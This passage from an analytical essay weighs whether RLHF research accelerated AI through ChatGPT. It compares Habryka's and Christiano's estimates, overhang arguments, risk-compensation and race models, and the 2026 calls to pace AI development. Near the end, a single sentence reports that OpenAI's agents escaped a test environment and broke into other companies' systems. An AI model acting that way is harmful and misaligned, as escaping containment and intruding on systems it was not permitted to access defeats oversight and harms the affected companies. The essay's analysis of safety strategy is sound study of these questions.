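He was making his own case harder than necessary, as someone pointed out in his defense. Independent causes partly cancel, because some push investment up while others push it down, so their typical sizes don't simply add. Their squares do. A hundred separate causes, each typically worth $10 billion in one direction or the other, produce a typical swing of only

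√(100 × 10²) = 100

billion dollars. If Habryka's 50 percent is the typical swing, it comes to $100 billion on the lower total and $250 billion on the higher one. Products account for half of its square, and ChatGPT's share of that half is

10² / (½ × 100²) = 2%

10² / (½ × 250²) ≈ 0.3%

A $10 billion effect is therefore much less far-fetched than either man first thought. The existence of many other causes is no reason to rule out such an effect from ChatGPT, but that doesn't show it had one.

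When several causes are all necessary, their individual effects can also add up to more than the total effect. One commenter gave the example of two founders who would not have started their company without each other, so each can claim the whole company. Suppose ChatGPT would have attracted no new money if GPT-3.5, RLHF or the free chat page had been missing. Removing RLHF would then lose the full $10 billion, and so would removing the chat page. If the three split the credit equally, each gets $3.3 billion. A researcher deciding whether to work on RLHF should use the full amount, because that is what depends on the decision. The equal split is more suitable for assigning praise or blame.

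OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT was a separate cause. Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant months earlier and used it for research without attracting much attention. Christiano concluded that critics should object when a company creates hype for its own advantage, not when safety research makes a product viable. This is a reasonable judgment about responsibility, but researchers who give a company a more attractive product should expect the company to sell it, as OpenAI had already done with InstructGPT.

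RLHF may also have sped up AI by giving people a reason to build larger models, an effect that Habryka's estimate leaves out. Ngo writes that Amodei justified scaling up GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI largely by arguing that it would help alignment research. In 2019 Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao that OpenAI wanted a model strong enough for people to give it feedback and discuss human values with it. Irving recalled that his team struggled to get models to obey instructions, then decided to "just make the language models stronger".

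As far as Ngo knows, Christiano opposed this strategy inside OpenAI. Christiano thinks safety researchers' role in training large language models is a stronger argument that they did harm than anything they did with RLHF. But if the wish to use human feedback was part of the reason for training larger models, the two kinds of work are hard to separate.

### The overhang reply

Christiano also argued that slowing AI by avoiding RLHF would have achieved little. People would have underestimated AI for longer, creating an overhang, in which progress is delayed and then comes faster and more abruptly. Companies would have spent less at first, then raised their spending faster once they saw what the models could do. He would much prefer the training of the first transformative AI to cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because a developer already spending $10 billion has less room to scale up suddenly.

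He also expected most of the effective safety work to happen when AI systems are close to being dangerous, because researchers can then study the failures that matter. On this view, an extra week in 2018, when few people worked on AI risk, was worth much less than an extra week shortly before dangerous AI. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he estimates that these effects cancel most of the benefit of a delay. For instance, if a world without RLHF fell 12 weeks behind and later made up 9, it would gain only 3 weeks, and the last stretch before dangerous AI would go by faster.

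Abilities can go unused. TeamDay's *John Schulman* quotes Schulman as saying that, with full hindsight, a few people could probably have built something at the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. OpenAI finished training GPT-3.5 in early 2022, so the hardware may have been good enough about three years before anyone knew how to use it. This supports the idea of an overhang, but it is a problem for Christiano's conclusion. If a gap can last three years, other people do not always catch up quickly, and holding back a useful method might have meaningfully delayed progress.

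Ngo objects to this kind of reasoning. The simplest model of progress is that work takes time, so work done earlier lets people do more later. For an overhang to cancel this effect, something else has to limit later progress. Ngo complains that safety researchers used overhangs to defend speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that some other bottleneck would remain. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued that faster progress in algorithms would relieve a possible overhang of computing power. Ngo stopped believing him after hearing that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the supply of computing power.

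Chips were the most plausible bottleneck, but Ngo thinks that argument is now doubtful too. According to figures he cites, AI investment made up 39 percent of real US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and five technology companies now spend more on capital investment than the whole world invests in producing oil and natural gas. He adds that several safety researchers, including Christiano, now take seriously the possibility that AI systems will soon improve AI software very quickly without more chips. In that case, a chip shortage would not slow the final stage.

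The investment figures are far larger than $10 billion, but they don't settle the original dispute. Christiano could say that spending on this scale must have deeper causes than one chatbot. Habryka could say that ChatGPT started the boom, so counting a single year's money misses most of its effect. The totals fit both accounts, and nobody can observe what the 2025 economy would have been without ChatGPT.

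Some people who do this kind of research have become less confident in parts of the defense. Sam Marks leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems at tasks that people struggle to judge. In a reply to Ngo, he still calls RLHF the right first step but considers the overhang arguments "bad or half-baked in retrospect". Marks agrees that alignment research has often made AI more valuable and so attracted investment. He thinks this is basically inevitable, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are problems of alignment. He also points out that companies still compete mainly on how intelligent their models are, which suggests that alignment research accounts for the smaller part of AI's commercial growth.

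Irving later left DeepMind for the UK AI Security Institute. In explaining the move, he wrote that technical safety work inside AI companies "speeds up the overall rate of progress on AI" as well as improving safety. He thought the arguments for accepting this were correct in many cases but found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

Ngo calls ChatGPT's launch one of the most accelerating events in the history of AI, but he doesn't estimate the speedup in weeks. He also isn't confident that the acceleration has been bad for the world, because he doesn't trust himself to reason reliably about consequences on that scale.

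## How the two effects could be weighed against each other

RLHF could have both spread a safety method and sped up the whole field, because both effects come from making AI products more useful. Both arguments can therefore be right, and whether the 2022 findings were good news depends on how large each effect is.

### A model with four quantities

Suppose that some company will eventually build an AI system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. An alignment bonus makes this company more likely to use the safety method, but it also makes the system arrive sooner, so researchers have less time to prepare. In symbols,

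net reduction in risk = a · m − t · v

where a is the rise in the chance that the company uses the method, m is how much the method lowers the chance of a catastrophe, t is the number of weeks lost, and v is how much each of those weeks would have lowered that chance.

The numbers below are invented, although six weeks is in the range that Habryka's estimates imply for RLHF.

| Quantity | A week is worth little | A week is worth more |
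|---|---|---|
| Rise in adoption (a) | 20% | 20% |
| Risk the method removes (m) | 2 points | 2 points |
| Weeks lost (t) | 6 | 6 |
| Risk a week would remove (v) | 0.02 points | 0.1 points |
| Benefit (a · m) | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |
| Cost (t · v) | 0.12 points | 0.6 points |
| Net reduction in risk | 0.28 points | −0.2 points |

The columns differ only in the value they assign to a week, and that difference is enough to change the net result from a gain to a loss. The two effects balance when a week is worth 0.4 / 6, or about 0.067 points.

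Changing the other quantities can also reverse the result. If the time lost were two days, closer to what Christiano's figures imply, a week would have to be worth 1.4 points before the cost exceeded the benefit. But a bonus gives companies a reason to train for helpfulness, not necessarily for harmlessness. If it raised adoption of the risk-reducing part by only 2 percent, the benefit would be 0.04 points and even the left-hand column would show a loss. And if RLHF mostly hides bad behavior, as Wentworth feared, m is negative and both effects are harmful.

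If someone else would have developed RLHF anyway, as Christiano argues, then both the time lost and the benefit were smaller, and the benefit may shrink by more, so his point doesn't clearly favor either side. A company that builds dangerous AI many years later would have RLHF whoever invented it. The remaining benefit is mainly the head start for research on better methods, which Christiano has conceded was worth less than he hoped.

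### Risk compensation

The model assumes that companies behave the same way after a method makes their systems safer. They may instead respond by taking more risk, which economists call risk compensation, just as drivers may go faster in safer cars.

In *Notes on risk compensation*, Philip Trammell (2024) suggests RLHF as a possible case of risk compensation. RLHF makes AI more reliable, so some companies may feel comfortable releasing more capable, and perhaps more dangerous, models than they otherwise would. Trammell doesn't claim to know how large the effect is for AI, but works out when it should be large.

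In his model, people outside a company do an amount S of safety work, and the company then chooses how capable to make its AI, C. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S), so it falls with capability and rises with safety work. The company maximizes

e^(−C/S) · (C + k)

Here a catastrophe is worth zero to the company, a world without advanced AI is worth k, and each unit of capability adds one to k. If S is the amount of safety work, the company's best choice of capability is C = S − k, or no AI if that is negative. More safety work therefore leads the company to build a more capable system. The table shows the chance of survival when safety work doubles from 10 to 20, with the company's choice of capability in parentheses.

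| Company's situation | Safety work 10 | Safety work 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers no AI to a catastrophe (k = 5) | 61% (5) | 47% (15) |
| Considers them equally bad (k = 0) | 37% (10) | 37% (20) |
| Considers no AI even worse (k = −5) | 22% (15) | 29% (25) |
| k = 5, but capability above 5 is useless | 61% (5) | 78% (5) |

Safety work backfires in the top row, which also has the most reasonable preferences. There, a company that values the world as it is holds back while AI is dangerous and stops holding back as AI gets safer. In the bottom row, the company has no use for more capability, so the whole safety gain remains.

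Trammell illustrates both situations with aircraft. If planes still crashed as often per flight as the Wright brothers' prototypes did, hardly anyone would fly, and fewer planes would crash than do today. But once flying was common, further safety work greatly reduced the risk per flight, because flying recklessly would save passengers only a little time and money.

The same formula can include an alignment bonus. Suppose that RLHF doubles the usefulness of each unit of capability, so the company maximizes e^(−C/S) · (2C + k). With k at 5 and safety work at 10, it now chooses a capability of 7.5 instead of 5, and the chance of survival falls from 61 to 47 percent. If the company wanted only as much usefulness as before, it could cut capability to 2.5, and the chance of survival would rise to 78 percent. Shlegeris's hope that RLHF would let companies manage with less capable models depends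 on companies choosing to cut capability in this way. They have kept building more capable models since 2022, though they might have done so without RLHF.

A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* doubted that AI companies were holding back at all. If they push ahead as fast as they can whatever the risk, safety work can't make them less careful, so it is simply good. Trammell agreed that there was little restraint in 2024 but thought this could well change once AI systems offered enormous benefits along with large risks. By this reasoning, RLHF probably caused little risk compensation in 2022, when safety concerns did little to limit what companies built, but later safety methods might cause more.

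### Safety gains in a race

Competition gives companies another reason to convert safety into performance. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive model of companies racing to build a risky technology. For any given state of knowledge, a company can make its system safer only by accepting worse performance. A safety breakthrough allows more safety at the same performance or more performance at the same safety, and a company afraid of losing the race will use at least some of the breakthrough to improve performance.

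Companies can use a safety breakthrough to pursue more performance, which can cancel the entire safety gain, according to *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* by Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Trager. This doesn't happen when companies are already at a performance boundary, where improving performance further is prohibitively expensive, because they can then only use the breakthrough to become safer. Small improvements may therefore achieve nothing until alignment is cheap enough for companies to reach the boundary, after which further improvements reduce risk. In this model, safety research helps most when companies care little about safety, because they are at the boundary from the start.

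A safety improvement can raise the total risk only if it works at every level of performance and the model uses a particular formula for who wins the race. Modeling Cooperation considers both assumptions restrictive and the outcome "highly unlikely to apply in practice".

The model also leaves out the case that matters most for RLHF, where safety research moves the performance boundary itself, roughly as an alignment bonus does. Modeling Cooperation expects some risk compensation in that case, but less than when companies are far from the boundary. This expectation is a judgment given in a footnote, not a result of the model.

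*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies a similar race, in which three companies divide their computing power between capability research, safety research and serving customers. The race starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A company that finishes early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe would ruin all three. Gan assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if the companies put half of their computing power into capability research. That figure comes from a published scenario, and Gan calls the calibration illustrative.

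In one test, Gan made safety research 25 percent more productive. If the companies had kept racing at the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would have fallen from 75 to 63 percent. But they increased the share of computing used for capability research from 50 to 61 percent, so the chance fell only to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled between 26 and 34 percent of the safety gain.

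Adding this to the weighing model gives

net reduction in risk = a · m · (1 − f) − t · v

where f is the fraction of the gain that companies give back. With f at 0.3, the benefit in the invented example falls from 0.4 to 0.28 points. When a week is worth 0.02 points, this still exceeds the cost of 0.12, and the result turns negative only when f passes 0.7.

How companies respond may also depend on the kind of safety gain. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied two firms that can race or slow down at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed g, as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and a disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. In the simplest version, the risk per unit of time is then a constant λ. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. The conditions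 are

pacing can last if λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

racing can last if λ ≤ (1 − g)α

With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, pacing can last only if the risk is at least 0.5, and racing only if it is at most 1. At a risk of 0.8, either can last. If a method halves the risk to 0.4, pacing can no longer last, because the firms have too little to fear. If a different method raises g, the speed of safety research, from 0.5 to 0.7, the two limits fall to 0.3 and 0.6. The risk of 0.8 is then above both limits, so pacing can last but racing can't.

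Advocates hoped that RLHF would both make each new AI model less dangerous and help researchers develop better safety methods. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model would have more reason to race if RLHF mainly did the first, and more reason to slow down if it mainly did the second, as Christiano and Cotra hoped. Real companies may also care about harm to other people, which would make pacing easier, but Fudenberg and Koh leave this out.

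### More competitors

The weighing model includes the weeks lost because of ChatGPT's success but not the companies that success drew into the AI race. In a comment under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka wrote that, apart from the lost time, these companies' entry worried him most. He considered Google and Microsoft much less careful than the leading AI labs, and thought AI would be much harder to regulate with both of them committed to it. Another commenter replied that large companies often support rules that burden smaller competitors more, and that sudden breakthroughs could make the public want regulation.

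Additional competitors could matter more than a few weeks. In Gan's calibration, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two racing companies, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four, because each company can take the prize from more rivals. These differences depend heavily on Gan's assumptions, but they are far larger than any harm in the invented example. Not all of the added risk can be attributed to RLHF, since Google was already developing language models and might have entered the race anyway.

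Latecomers may also behave differently from leaders. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) cites experiments in which people often took greater risks when they were unlikely to win a contest. The study itself found that falling behind drove unsafe development in a two-player game that imitates an AI race.

### What a week is worth

Gan also calculates how much risk an extra month would remove during the race. At the companies' chosen speed, it would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard, so with that chance at 75 percent the change is about

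0.25 × 8.3 = 2.1

percentage points a month, or 0.5 points a week. When Gan assumes a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead, the extra month lowers the hazard by 0.017, which comes to about 0.3 points a week.

Both figures are well above the 0.067 points at which the two effects balance in the invented example. If the weeks lost to ChatGPT were worth as much as weeks in the middle of Gan's race, the bonus would have done more harm than good in that example. But those weeks came when AI was much less capable, and people disagree about how much such weeks are worth.

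Delay helps in Gan's model only because it gives researchers time to learn. Each month of safety research removes about 8 percent of the danger still ahead. Without learning, slowing down would make a catastrophe more likely, because the world would spend longer with dangerous systems. Gan assumes a constant rate of learning, so an early month of research is as productive as a late one and also protects against everything that follows. This assumption is close to the view of critics who regret any lost time.

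Christiano expects most useful safety work to come late. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he wrote that bringing a ChatGPT-style awakening forward by a week was "not a major cost" and might even have been good.

Suppose 200 people work on safety in the early period and 5,000 shortly before dangerous AI arrives. Six early weeks then amount to 1,200 person-weeks, about a quarter of what the later group does in one week. For six early weeks to be worth six late ones, each early researcher would have to achieve as much as 25 later ones.

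That is possible if early researchers invent the methods and train the people that later researchers depend on. Christiano relies on something like this when he defends his early work on RLHF as a foundation for harder research. He can't consistently value that early work highly while treating all other early safety research as nearly worthless. Critics who consider every early week of safety research highly valuable have a similar problem, because the weeks spent on RLHF may have been highly valuable too, unless that research was unusually useless or harmful.

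Even if early weeks are worth little, an early speedup could still shorten the dangerous period. If ChatGPT brought in money and competitors that stayed, companies might also move faster through the last months, when safety research would be most productive. Christiano's overhang argument implies the opposite, that an early delay would have made those last months go by faster. So we can't tell from the date RLHF arrived whether the weeks lost were early or late ones.

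### Calls for more time

By 2026 many people at AI companies thought that time was running short. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 1,134 of their employees published an open letter on July 28. The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It argues that society "may need the option to buy time", while competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted to prepare for a slowdown but did not ask for an immediate one.

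Schulman, Leike and Amodei, who helped develop RLHF or turn it into products, signed the letter. They could have done so without regretting that work, because the letter concerns AI that is close to automating AI research, and someone who shares Christiano's view would expect a week at that stage to be worth far more than a week in 2022.

After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into other companies' systems, Sam Altman also said that AI development might have to be paced (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In September, Amodei called for slower development of AI capabilities, and state lawmakers urged the companies to agree on a pacing framework, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

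If these efforts succeed, they could add much more time than RLHF is likely to have taken away. In Gan's model, a shared limit on capability research lengthens the race from 18 months to 69, while a single company that adopts the same limit alone achieves only 27 percent of the reduction in risk. The accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House on September 29 provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. Without an agreement that limits speed, the companies can't easily recover the weeks they have lost.
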